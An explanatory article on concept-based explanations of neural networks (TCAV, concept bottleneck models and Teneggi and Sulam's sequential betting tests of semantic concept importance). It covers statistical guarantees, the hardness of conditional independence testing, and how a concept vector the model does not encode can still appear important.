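# Are the concepts a user chooses represented in a model, and are they the most informative ones for the task?

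## How do explanations in terms of named concepts work?

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make the predictions of machine-learning models understandable to people. It describes what a neural network does in terms of properties that a person can name, such as "stripes", "wheels" or "irregular border". An image classifier works on pixel values, which few people reason about. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, give the example of a radiologist who wants to know whether the size and spiculation (spiky outline) of a lung nodule contributed to a model's estimate of its malignancy. Older methods produce a heatmap, which colours the regions of the image that most affected the prediction. A heatmap can mark the nodule, but the radiologist still has to guess which of its properties mattered.

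In this literature, a concept is a property that each input has to some degree. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that assigns every input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). This definition doesn't refer to any model, so a user can ask about the same concept in any model, and whether a particular model computes anything like it is a separate empirical question.

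### A model in two parts

Most of these methods start by splitting a trained network in two at one of its layers. The first part, the encoder f, turns an input x into a representation h = f(x), which is a list of d numbers. The second part, the head g, turns the representation into a prediction g(h). The space of all such lists is called the feature space.

A 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph of a mole enters the model as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The encoder reduces them to a representation of perhaps 512 numbers, none of which has a name. From these the head computes one score per class, such as "benign" and "malignant", and the model predicts the class with the higher score. In the simplest case the head is linear, meaning that each class has its own list of weights and its score is the inner product of the weights and the representation (the sum of the products of matching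 entries), plus a constant.

The user chooses which layer of the model to examine, and this choice can affect how accurately a concept is recognised. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained small classifiers to recognise concepts at successive layers of an image network. The classifiers recognised colours accurately at every layer, while their accuracy for more abstract concepts, such as objects, rose towards the later layers.

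### From a word to a direction

A concept exists in a person's head and a representation is a list of numbers, so the user needs something to connect the two. Kim and colleagues used example images. To test for stripes, a user collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, and runs both through the encoder. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups of representations. This classifier is a probe, a small model that predicts a concept label from a representation. Its boundary is a flat surface in feature space. The concept vector, which Kim and colleagues call a concept activation vector (CAV), is at right angles to that surface and points towards the striped examples. For one class, they used only 30 pictures per concept, taken from a search engine. A simpler method subtracts the average representation of the random images from the average representation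 of the concept images. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) list it among the current variants in *α-TCAV*.

Vision-language models make the example images unnecessary. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Training pulls the vectors of matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart, so the vectors for a photograph of a cat and the phrase "a photo of a cat" end up close. The user types "stripes", and the text encoder's output serves as the concept vector. This takes little effort, but it works directly only for a model whose image representations share a space with a text encoder's outputs.

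Instead of a concept vector, researchers can use concept labels, which people make by examining the inputs. For example, radiologists record whether a knee x-ray shows a bone spur, and birdwatchers record the colour of a wing. Researchers can train a model to predict these labels or use them directly as concept values, as Teneggi and Sulam did in one experiment on bird photographs. The labels describe the input and don't depend on the model that later processes it. They are expensive to collect, and in medicine they require experts.

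The concept score of an input is the inner product ⟨c, h⟩ of a concept vector c and the input's representation h. For example, in a toy feature space with three dimensions, let the representation of the mole be h = (2, 1, 0) and the concept vector for "irregular border" be c = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The concept score is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 = 2. Many authors first scale both vectors to length one, so that the score is the cosine of the angle between them and lies between −1 and 1, as *Generative Models* (2026) notes for CLIP. For the mole, the scaled score is about 0.89. Teneggi and Sulam interpret the scaled score as the amount of the concept in the representation. This interpretation assumes that c represents irregular borders, but a score can be computed for any vector, whether or not it represents the concept.

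### Testing with concept activation vectors

The best-known use of concept vectors is Kim and colleagues' method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). It measures how much the score for a class, such as "zebra", depends on a concept, such as "striped".

1. The user picks a layer, a class k and a concept, and collects concept images and random images.
2. The encoder turns both sets into representations. A linear probe learns to tell them apart, and its normal, scaled to length one, becomes the concept vector v.
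3. For each image of class k, the method works out how the class score would change if the representation moved a very small step along v. Written out, the sensitivity is S(x) = lim (g_k(h + εv) − g_k(h)) / ε as ε goes to 0, which equals the inner product of v with the gradient of the class score at h.
4. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is greater than zero.
5. The user repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with a fresh batch of random images each time, and runs a t-test of whether the scores differ from 0.5 on average.

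In the toy space, suppose the head is linear and gives "malignant" the weights (1, −0.5, 2). The mole's class score is 1.5, ignoring the constant. A step of 0.1 along the vector for "irregular border" raises the score to 1.52, so the sensitivity is 0.2 and the mole counts as one image in favour. With a linear head the gradient is the same everywhere, so every image of the class counts the same way and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Intermediate values appear when the part of the network after the cut is non-linear.

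The repetition in the last step guards against meaningless vectors. A probe trained on any two sets of images, even random ones, produces a vector. If that vector is unrelated to the class, moving along it should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it, which is the reason for the comparison with 0.5. In the zebra experiments, this check removed a layer at which "dotted" had received a high score.

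Kim and colleagues also tested the method in a case where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They wrote captions into pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and varied how often the caption agreed with the picture. They then removed the captions and measured how much accuracy each network lost, which indicated whether it had relied on the picture or the words. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. This setting favoured the method because they had put both candidate concepts into the data themselves.

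Their medical case had no such control. A model graded diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 to 4. At grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors associate with that grade and low for an irrelevant one. At grade 1, the score for aneurysms was fairly high, although doctors treat them as a sign of a higher grade. This is consistent with the model's errors, since it often rated grade 1 cases as grade 2.

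Schnoor and colleagues distinguish between whether a network encodes a concept, which TCAV assesses with the probe's accuracy, and whether the network uses the concept for its prediction, which TCAV assesses with the sensitivities. The TCAV score keeps only the sign of each sensitivity, so the score for a concept with almost no influence can change from one run to the next. To fix this, they propose replacing the yes-or-no count with a gradual one.

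### Models that predict through concepts

Unlike TCAV, which examines a trained model without changing it, a concept bottleneck model has the concepts built in. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks that first predict a list of concepts from the image and then predict the answer from those concepts only. For knee x-rays, the networks used 10 concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to predict the grade of osteoarthritis. For bird photographs, they used 112 attributes to identify the species from 200 options. A user can correct a predicted concept by hand and see how the answer changes.

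The bottleneck models were about as accurate as ordinary networks. The best ones had a typical error of 0.418 in the x-ray grade, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On birds the ordinary network did better, getting 17.5% of species wrong against 19.9%. The drawback of bottleneck models is that somebody has to supply concept labels for the training images.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoided most of that labelling by converting existing networks. They kept the encoder fixed, obtained concept vectors from a separate labelled dataset or from CLIP's text encoder, and used these vectors to score each image on each concept. They then trained a sparse linear model, one with many weights at zero, to predict the class from the scores. With eight dermatological concepts, the converted model distinguished benign from malignant lesions almost as well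 as the original (0.947 against 0.963 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). With 170 everyday concepts on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70% to 52%, which they attributed to a concept list too limited for fine distinctions. Adding a second path directly from the representation to the prediction recovered most of the loss, but that path doesn't use named concepts.

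High accuracy is weak evidence that the concept scores mean what their names suggest. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) shows that random vectors can reach competitive accuracy when they replace the concept vectors. The weights of a post-hoc bottleneck also explain the new linear model, which may differ from the network that a hospital runs. For this reason, Teneggi and Sulam keep the original network and test whether its predictions depend statistically on the concept scores.

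### Independence and information

Two quantities A and B are statistically dependent when knowing one changes the probabilities of the other. Otherwise they are independent, and P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B). For example, two tosses of a fair coin are independent.

Suppose a bag holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin blindly and tosses it twice. Each toss, taken by itself, has an even chance of heads. But if the first toss lands heads, the coin is probably the one that usually lands heads, and the chance of heads on the second toss rises to 82%, so the tosses are dependent. Once we know which coin was drawn, the first toss no longer helps predict the second, so the tosses are conditionally independent given the coin.

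Mutual information measures how strongly two variables, A and B, depend on each other. It is the average of log₂[P(A, B) / (P(A) × P(B))] over all outcomes, in bits, and it is zero exactly when A and B are independent. The mutual information between the two tosses of the hidden coin is 0.32 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to know the second toss for certain, and it falls to zero once the coin is known.

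As with the tosses, whether a concept is important can depend on whether the user asks about it alone or alongside other concepts. In Teneggi and Sulam's example, a classifier's score for "dog" depends on the concept "stick", because dogs often appear with sticks, but may be independent of "stick" given "tail" and "paws".

All the methods so far start from concepts the user names. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network trained, without concept labels, to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to decades of work on sparse coding. People try to name the directions after training, and *Concept frustration* (2026) notes that the procedure does not select them for relevance to the task.

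### Two doubts about the user's concepts

Teneggi and Sulam let users test any concepts they choose, and they acknowledge two limitations of this freedom. The model's feature space may represent the chosen concepts poorly, and other concepts may be more informative about the task. The first problem depends on the encoder as well as the concept. One can investigate the second without the model, using only concept labels and the correct answers for the task.

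A model that classifies skin lesions can represent a concept that is uninformative about the diagnosis. Dermatologists check for melanoma, a skin cancer, with the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, evolving). *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares the contents of a skin-lesion model with this rule, and reports one neuron that responds to the scale bar of a ruler and another that responds to blue plasters, neither of which is a sign of disease. If a clinic's staff laid a ruler beside every second lesion, whatever they suspected, the ruler would be independent of the diagnosis and have zero mutual information with it, but the encoder could still represent it. Such a concept may still do harm, since the model in the study used the scale bar somewhat more for "melanoma" than for other classes.

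"Evolving" is the opposite case, a concept that is informative but not encoded. Change over time is a warning sign, but an encoder that receives a single photograph cannot compare it with an earlier one. At most, the representation encodes something that tends to accompany change, and the SemanticLens study used "crusty surface" for the letter E.

Encoders can also differ in how reliably they represent the same concept. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe a blue-whitish veil over a lesion as a useful indicator of melanoma, but warn that CLIP represents such specialised concepts less reliably than everyday ones. The SemanticLens study, however, found components for the veil in its skin-lesion model.

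The ten knee concepts in Koh and colleagues' study are informative for grading x-rays, because radiologists use them directly for that task. Linear probes on an ordinary network recovered these concepts with a typical error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 to 0.54 for the bottleneck models, yet the ordinary network graded the x-rays nearly as well. This means that a network can grade x-rays well without holding the concepts in the linear form that a concept vector requires. The concepts may still have been present, since a linear probe can miss information that a network holds in non-linear form.

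In *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) tested how informative concepts are without using an image model. They assembled 20,411 records of skin conditions with labels for 48 clinical concepts, and trained classifiers to predict one of nine disease groups from the labels alone. With all 48 concepts, the classifier scored 0.829 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. With only the seven concepts that don't describe shape, colour or texture, it scored 0.530. A user who chose concepts only from those seven would have proper clinical terms that carry almost no information about the disease group, however well an encoder represented them. The figures are rough because a language model extracted many of the labels from captions, so a sign that the caption didn't mention can be recorded as absent. They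 also apply only to nine broad groups, and a concept that is useless at that level may still separate two particular diseases.

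## What does a statistical test of a concept's importance decide?

Teneggi and Sulam test whether a trained model's predictions depend on the concepts a user supplies. For an image with representation H, the model's score for one class is Ŷ = g(H), and the score of concept j is Z_j = ⟨c_j, H⟩.

A statistical test of a concept's importance starts from the null hypothesis that the concept doesn't matter, and rejects it when the data are hard to reconcile with it. Rejecting a null hypothesis that is true is called a false rejection, or Type I error. The user sets a significance level α, often 0.05, and a valid test makes this error with a probability of at most α. The power of a test is its probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is false. Validity alone isn't enough, because a test that never rejects anything is valid but has no power.

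### Three null hypotheses

The global null hypothesis is Ŷ ⊥ Z_j, meaning that the prediction is independent of the concept score over the whole population of images.

The global conditional null hypothesis is Ŷ ⊥ Z_j | Z_−j, where Z_−j is all the other concept scores on the list. Rejecting it means concept j carries information about the prediction that the other concepts lack. In the earlier dog example, a test should reject the global null hypothesis for "stick", but it may not reject the global conditional one if "tail" and "paws" are on the list.

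The local null hypothesis concerns a concept j and one image with concept scores z. The user picks a subset S of the other concepts and considers all representations whose scores for those concepts equal the image's scores. Ŷ_S is the distribution of the head's predictions over this group. The user then narrows the group to representations that also match the image on concept j, which gives a second distribution, Ŷ_S∪{j}. Under the null hypothesis, the two distributions are the same. A concept can matter for one image without mattering for its class. For example, "fishing" was locally important for a photograph of an English springer spaniel in water, although it may not be globally important for that breed.

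All three hypotheses concern how numbers vary together across images or representations. Unlike TCAV, the tests don't measure how sensitive the class score is to the concept vector. Even for a linear head, checking whether the concept vector is at right angles to the head's weights can't replace the test, because Teneggi and Sulam prove that neither right angles nor independence implies the other.

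### Testing by betting

In a classical test, the researcher fixes the number of observations in advance, collects them all and computes a p-value, which is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Checking the results partway through and then deciding whether to continue raises the rate of false rejections. Teneggi and Sulam instead use testing by betting, in which an imaginary bettor repeatedly stakes money against the null hypothesis.

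The bettor starts with a wealth of K_0 = 1. In round t, the wealth becomes

K_t = K_(t−1) × (1 + v_t κ_t).

Here v_t is the fraction of wealth the bettor stakes, and κ_t is the payoff, a number between −1 and 1 that depends on the new data. The bettor must choose the stake and the payoff rule before seeing those data. The game is fair if the average payoff is zero whenever the null hypothesis is true. The test rejects the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

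This rule rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time because nobody can expect to profit from a fair game. When the null hypothesis is true, the average wealth of many bettors stays at 1, whatever rule they use for stopping. If more than 5% of them stopped with a wealth of 20, their wealth alone would raise the average above 1 (0.05 × 20 = 1), and the others couldn't offset it because wealth never falls below zero. The 5% limit applies to the probability of ever reaching 20, so the researcher can check the result after every round and stop at any time.

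If the bettor always stakes half the wealth (v = 0.5), a steady payoff of 0.6 multiplies the wealth by 1.3 each round, and it passes 20 in round 12. A steady payoff of 0.2 multiplies the wealth by 1.1 each round, and it passes 20 in round 32. Stronger dependence allows higher payoffs and therefore earlier rejection, which is why Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by their rejection times. Two p-values below 0.05 don't provide such a ranking, because a p-value doesn't measure effect size.

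Because real payoffs fluctuate, the bettor can lose everything by staking too much, even on a favourable game. Podkopaev, Blöbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing*, give the example of a bet that wins the stake with probability 3/5 and otherwise loses it. Staking a fifth of the bettor's wealth each time makes that wealth grow without limit, while staking two fifths drives it to zero. Both groups therefore use a rule that adjusts the stake based on earlier payoffs.

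The theory behind the ranking is incomplete. For one version of the global test, Podkopaev and colleagues proved that wealth grows exponentially if the variables are dependent, and that the guaranteed minimum growth rate rises with the strength of the dependence. Teneggi and Sulam describe guarantees on the rejection times of their own tests as an open question, although the times behaved as expected in their experiments. Rejection time measures how easily a particular payoff rule detects the dependence, not how far the prediction would move if the concept changed.

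### How the payoffs work

For the global hypothesis, Teneggi and Sulam use a sequential kernelized independence test (SKIT), which Podkopaev and colleagues designed. Each round takes two new images, each with a prediction and a concept score. Swapping the concept scores between the images produces two artificial prediction-score pairs. If predictions and concept scores are independent, the artificial pairs have the same distribution as the real ones. The round counts as evidence against independence if the real pairs resemble earlier data more than the artificial pairs do.

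The test uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two values are. The experiments mostly use the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which equals 1 for identical values and falls smoothly towards 0 as they move apart. Given a prediction and a concept score, the test compares each with the corresponding value for every earlier image. It averages the product of the two similarities over those images, then subtracts the product of their separate averages. The result, ρ, is positive for pairs of values around which earlier images occur more often than they would if predictions and concept scores were independent.

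Suppose, for example, that half of the earlier mole images had high scores for both "malignant" and "irregular border", and the other half had low scores for both. For simplicity, let the kernel be 1 for two high or two low values and 0 otherwise. For a pair of high scores, ρ = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a pair of low scores gives the same result. For a high score with a low one, ρ = 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If the next two images are one of each kind, the two real pairs contribute 0.25 each, and subtracting the two swapped pairs, at −0.25 each, adds another 0.5. The total is 1, which tanh compresses to a payoff of 0.76. A bettor who staked half their wealth now has 1.38 times as much as before. If the two images are of the same kind, swapping changes nothing and the payoff is zero.

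The global conditional test, c-SKIT, replaces Z_j with a draw from its distribution given the image's other concept scores, because a simply swapped score would no longer fit them. To test "stick", it keeps the prediction and the scores for "tail" and "paws", and draws a new "stick" score typical of photographs with those "tail" and "paws" scores. If "stick" adds no information about the prediction, the real combinations are indistinguishable from those with a replaced score. The payoff compares the two in the same way as before.

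This step requires the conditional distribution of each concept score, which nobody knows for real photographs. Teneggi and Sulam estimate it from a stored set of images. They weight each stored image by how closely its other concept scores match those of the current image, draw one image according to these weights, and use its score for concept j plus random noise. Betting saves computation because the test draws one replacement per round and can stop early, whereas a classical version would resample the whole dataset around a hundred times.

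The local test, x-SKIT, needs whole representations rather than single scores. It draws a full set of concept scores that agrees with the image on the chosen concepts, finds the stored image with the closest scores, and passes that image's representation through the head. The head therefore receives only representations that real images produce. With a list of 14 concepts, each concept could be tested with 8,192 possible subsets S of the other concepts, so Teneggi and Sulam fix the size of S and average over 100 tests with random subsets.

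### Testing many concepts at once

A user who tests 20 irrelevant concepts at α = 0.05 can get one false rejection on average. To correct for this, Teneggi and Sulam control the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are false.

They first run all the tests and record how each concept's wealth develops. With m concepts, the first one declared important must reach a wealth of m/α, which is 400 for 20 concepts. The second needs m/(2α), or 200, the third 133, and so on until no remaining concept reaches the threshold. In the earlier example, the concept with a payoff of 0.6 passes 400 in round 23. The concept with a payoff of 0.2 then needs only 200, which it passes in round 56, whereas it would pass 400 in round 63. The guarantee holds even if the concepts' wealths depend on each other, as they may here because all the concept scores come from the same images.

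### Experiments with known answers

Teneggi and Sulam first checked the tests on data for which they knew which variables were dependent. In one experiment, they generated three "concepts" from normal distributions and a response from a formula. The tests rejected a true null hypothesis in no more than about 5% of runs, and they rejected sooner when the dependence was stronger.

A second experiment involved a trained network. They placed coloured handwritten digits in a 4-by-4 grid and trained the network on 50,000 such images to count each kind of digit, which it did with over 99% accuracy. They built dependences between the counts into the images:

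- The number of green fives depended on the number of blue zeros.
- An extra red three appeared with a probability of 90% if the number of orange threes times the number of green fives was at least three, and with a probability of 10% otherwise.
- The numbers of blue twos and purple sevens had no connection with the number of red threes.

The prediction was the network's count of red threes, and the concepts were its counts of the other digits. The global test correctly treated blue twos and purple sevens as unimportant. Blue zeros are informative about red threes only through green fives. The conditional test with the RBF kernel correctly found that blue zeros added nothing once the other counts were known. With only 100 images, however, this test wrongly ranked blue twos above green fives.

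In the local test, green fives mattered in images with at least one orange three and didn't matter in images without any, which is correct. Grad-CAM, a heatmap method, marked only the red threes in all of these images, so its users would not have learned that green fives were relevant.

These conditions were favourable to the tests. The network counted every kind of digit almost perfectly, so it clearly encoded all the concepts. Teneggi and Sulam had also generated the data themselves, so they could sample from the exact conditional distributions. The results support the statistical method, but they don't show how well the conditional tests perform when those distributions must be estimated.

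### Experiments on photographs

The remaining experiments used eight vision-language models, including several versions of CLIP. The head compared an image's representation with the text encoder's vector for "a photo of a [class name]". Teneggi and Sulam compared the models' concept rankings using a rank correlation that gives more weight to the top of the list and is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed orders.

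Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) contains 37,322 photographs of 50 species, with labels that say which of 85 attributes each species has. For each of the ten species that the models classified best, the researchers tested ten attributes that the species has and ten that it lacks. They scored each method's ten highest-ranked attributes against the labels using F1, which here equals the share of those ten that the species has. The global test scored 0.65, the conditional test 0.57 and a post-hoc concept bottleneck 0.53. Rankings also agreed more across models for the two tests (0.50 and 0.46) than for the bottleneck (0.36).

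These F1 scores are modest. If a method selects ten of 20 attributes, and ten of the 20 are correct, its F1 score is the share of its selections that are correct, so random selection would score 0.5 on average. The global test found six or seven of the ten correct attributes, and the other two methods did little better than chance.

The tests' reject-or-not results distinguished the attributes even less. In the conference version of the paper, *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting*, Teneggi and Sulam explain that they used the top ten attributes because most had rejection rates above α. These rejections need not be errors, because the tests also count a concept as important if it lowers a prediction. For example, a low score for "stripes" can help to tell a giraffe from a zebra. The F1 score measures agreement with a list of the animal's attributes, but a model's predictions can also depend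 on attributes that the animal lacks.

For the local test, the researchers used CUB, a collection of 11,788 bird photographs in which people had labelled 312 attributes of each bird. They tested 14 attributes on each of 100 images, using the human labels in place of concept scores from the models. Labels that mark an attribute only as "present" or "absent" make conditional sampling simple, since one can draw from the images with matching labels.

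Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished classes, has no concept labels, so the concept scores came from each model's own text encoder. For each of 20 images, the researchers took ten words from SpLiCe, a method that describes a representation with a few words from a large vocabulary, and added four words that the post-hoc bottleneck gave little weight. The table compares the local test's results on the two datasets. "Verdict agreement" is the share of concepts for which the test gives the same result, important or not, on two models.

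| Concepts in S | CUB: rank agreement | CUB: verdict agreement | CUB: F1 | Imagenette: rank agreement | Imagenette: verdict agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

In one place, the text of the conference version gives 0.71 as the rank agreement on Imagenette, but the tables show 0.71 as the verdict agreement.

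Teneggi and Sulam give two reasons why agreement is lower on Imagenette than on CUB. On Imagenette, the concept values came from the models instead of human labels, and the test had to approximate the conditional distribution of the representations. The experiments differ in both of these respects and also in their images and concepts, so the figures don't show how much each reason contributed. The first reason is directly relevant to the doubt about representation, because two models with different vectors for "fishing" may rank the word differently even if their predictions depend on fishing to the same degree.

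The F1 score of 0.93 on CUB is also partly due to the design. The seven present attributes used for each image were those most typical of its species compared with birds in general, while the seven absent ones were chosen at random. Images selected for having a typical attribute include a larger share of that species, which raises the model's score for the species. Attributes that are present but common to most birds would have been a harder case.

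### What the error guarantee covers

The guarantee limits the probability of declaring a concept important when the null hypothesis is true. It applies to Z_j, the number the user supplied, and not to the word attached to it. If the vector for "spiculation" tracks the brightness of a nodule, a test can correctly find that the prediction depends on Z_j, and the radiologist will still draw the wrong conclusion.

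The guarantee also doesn't cover failures to reject. A concept may go undetected because the user had too few images or an unsuitable kernel. To detect every kind of dependence, a test needs a characteristic kernel, one that can distinguish any two distributions given enough data. The RBF kernel has this property for ordinary lists of numbers, but the linear kernel doesn't. In the conditional tests on artificial data, the linear kernel almost never led to a rejection, even when the dependence was strong. An unsuitable kernel makes the test less likely to detect a real dependence, but it doesn't cause false rejections.

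Errors in conditional sampling are more serious because they can make the game unfair. The conditional test is fair only if the replacement scores come from the right distribution. The global test doesn't have this requirement, because swapping scores between independently drawn images is fair under the null hypothesis whatever their distribution. In both experiments with known answers, the replacement scores came from the right distribution, and on photographs nobody knew which null hypotheses were true. The published experiments therefore don't measure how often c-SKIT falsely rejects when it relies on an estimated distribution.

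### Why conditional tests need assumptions

No general-purpose test of conditional independence can avoid assumptions of this kind. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that if a test has a false positive rate of at most α for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, its power against any dependence is also at most α. With α = 0.05, such a test detects a real dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting independence at random 5% of the time. The result holds for any number of observations.

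A continuous score almost never takes the same value twice, so a researcher can't collect many images with exactly the same score and check for dependence among them. Suppose a hidden coin toss influences both a model's prediction and its "stick" score. If the toss leaves no trace in the "tail" score, the prediction and "stick" are dependent given "tail". But if the tenth decimal place of the "tail" score records the toss, they are independent given "tail", because the exact score already contains the result. Someone who knew where to look could find this trace, but there are endless ways to hide one, and for any test and any number of images, some hidden trace makes the two situations look the same. A test that rarely rejects independence in the second situation must therefore rarely reject it in the first.

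The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary independence, which one can test by shuffling the data. It also requires the conditioning variable, Z, to be continuous. If Z has only two values, as a yes-or-no human label does, one can test for dependence separately among the images with each value. This becomes impractical with many labels, since 19 of them have 524,288 possible combinations, most of which would have no images.

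For continuous scores, Shah and Peters note that conditional independence becomes testable if the distribution of X given Z is known. Teneggi and Sulam assume this for the concept scores. The assumption is partly justified because concept scores can be computed without labels, so a user with many unlabelled images can estimate the distribution from a large sample. Estimating a distribution over about 20 concepts is also far easier than estimating one over pixels.

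If replacement values are drawn from an approximate distribution, a powerful test may detect that they differ from the real values and reject a true null hypothesis for that reason, as *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (He and Sutherland, 2026) points out. Suppose the prediction for "dog" depends only on "tail", and "stick" scores tend to rise with "tail" scores. If the sampler draws replacement "stick" scores from photographs whose "tail" scores are only roughly similar, the replacements fit the "tail" scores less closely than the real ones do. The test may then reject the null hypothesis, although "stick" adds no information about the prediction beyond what "tail" provides.

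The width of the weights in Teneggi and Sulam's sampler controls how closely the images have to match. They set it so that each estimate used the equivalent of 2,000 images, about a fifth of the 9,469 training images in Imagenette. They note that as the equivalent number of images grows, the conditioning weakens until the sampler ignores the other concepts. A smaller number gives a closer match but a noisier estimate.

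Betting makes the problem worse in one respect, because a test that runs indefinitely has unlimited chances to detect an error in the sampler. He and Sutherland therefore regard sequential tests as more demanding than tests with a fixed sample. They cite a 2026 proof by Waudby-Smith and colleagues that extends the impossibility result to sequential tests. He and Sutherland's method removes from each variable the part that the conditioning variable predicts, bets on whether the remainders vary together, and lowers the payoffs by a safety margin. In their experiments, it produced far fewer excess false rejections than earlier sequential tests. The exact guarantee holds only when the margin is known, and in practice they have to approximate it.

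Shah and Peters proposed another solution, the generalised covariance measure. It uses two regressions to predict X from Z and Y from Z, then tests whether the prediction errors are correlated. The test needs two accurate regressions instead of samples from a conditional distribution, so *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) relies on it to find predictive units inside a network. Statisticians have more experience judging regressions than conditional sampling, but the measure misses any dependence that leaves the prediction errors uncorrelated.

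## What does a test report when the model does not encode the concept?

Teneggi and Sulam's tests accept any concept vector, so every image gets a score even if the model doesn't encode the concept. CLIP's text encoder turns both "stripes" and "evolving" into vectors, and it would do the same with random letters. Whether or not the test rejects independence between the prediction and that score, the result doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

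### A meaningless direction can look important

Consider a feature space with two dimensions. Over the population of images, the entries H₁ and H₂ of the representation have a joint normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix

Σ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]].

H₁ therefore has variance 1, H₂ has variance 2, and H₂ tends to be low when H₁ is high. The head is linear with weights w = (1, 0), so its prediction is Ŷ = H₁ and does not depend on H₂.

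Suppose a user types "evolving" and the text encoder returns the vector (0, 1). The concept's score is then H₂. This vector is perpendicular to w, so changing H₂ would not change any prediction. But the correlation between H₂ and the prediction is −1/√(1 × 2), or −0.71, so a test can reject independence with a modest number of images. The user concludes that the malignancy score depends on whether the lesion is evolving, even though a single photograph cannot show whether a lesion is evolving.

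The vector (1, 1) isn't at right angles to w, and moving a representation along it raises the prediction. Its score is H₁ + H₂, whose covariance with H₁ is 1 − 1 = 0. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so a valid test at α = 0.05 rejects at most 5% of the time, however many images the user has. TCAV's sensitivity is 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 1), the reverse of what the independence test suggests.

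A unit vector at angle θ is (cos θ, sin θ), and the covariance of its score with the prediction is cos θ − sin θ. This is zero only at 45° and 225°, which are opposite directions on one line. In every other direction the score and the prediction are dependent, and a test will detect this with enough data. If someone picks the angle at random, the correlation has a 97% chance of exceeding 0.1 in absolute value. An ordinary correlation test needs about 780 images to detect a correlation of 0.1 four times out of five.

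In d dimensions, the covariance between the score and a linear prediction is cᵀΣw. The vectors for which it is zero form a flat surface with d − 1 dimensions, so a random vector almost never lies on it. But the dependence can be weak. If the representation has 512 uncorrelated entries with equal variance, a random vector's score typically has a correlation of about 0.04 with the prediction, and detecting that reliably takes about 4,000 images. The number of images therefore determines how weak a dependence the test can detect. Teneggi and Sulam used at most 400 images for each global test on photographs, and a user who ran the same tests on more images should expect more concepts to be classed as important.

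The same geometry may help explain why most attributes in the animal experiment had rejection rates above α, even though the species lacked half of them. The other possible reason is that the model uses attributes the species lacks, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

### Right angles and independence

The example agrees with Lemma 1 of Teneggi and Sulam, who show that in three or more dimensions, neither right angles nor independence implies the other. Their proof uses vectors of length one and gives a counterexample to each implication.

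Scores on two perpendicular vectors can still depend on each other. In the paper's example, H is drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and its first two entries are its scores on two perpendicular vectors. The squares of all the entries add up to 1, so if the first entry is 0.9, the second must lie between −0.44 and 0.44. Knowing one score therefore narrows the range of the other, even though their correlation is zero.

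For the other direction, they pair representations that have opposite concept scores but the same prediction. The table shows a small example with c = (1, 0, 0) and w = (0.5, 0.87, 0). Their inner product is 0.5, so the vectors are not at right angles. The four representations are equally likely, and the figures are rounded.

| Representation | Concept score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
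| (−0.5, 0.58, 0.65) | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| (0.5, −0.58, 0.65) | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| (−0.5, 0, 0.87) | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Each concept score occurs equally often with each prediction, so the score and the prediction are independent. This construction needs three dimensions when the vectors have length one. The normal example above needs only two because its representations vary in length.

For normally distributed representations, a right angle means cᵀw = 0 and independence means cᵀΣw = 0. The two conditions coincide for all concept vectors c only if Σw is parallel to w, for example when the representation's entries are uncorrelated and have the same variance.

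### Why human labels offer some protection

Now suppose the user replaces the score with a concept label C, which a person assigns by looking at the image. The head computes Ŷ from H alone, so anyone who knows H can work out Ŷ, and Ŷ can't reveal anything about C that H doesn't. In terms of mutual information,

I(C; Ŷ) ≤ I(C; H).

The information that H and Ŷ together provide about C equals I(C; H), because H determines Ŷ. It also equals I(C; Ŷ) plus whatever H adds once Ŷ is known, which can't be negative. So I(C; Ŷ) can't exceed I(C; H), a result known as the data-processing inequality.

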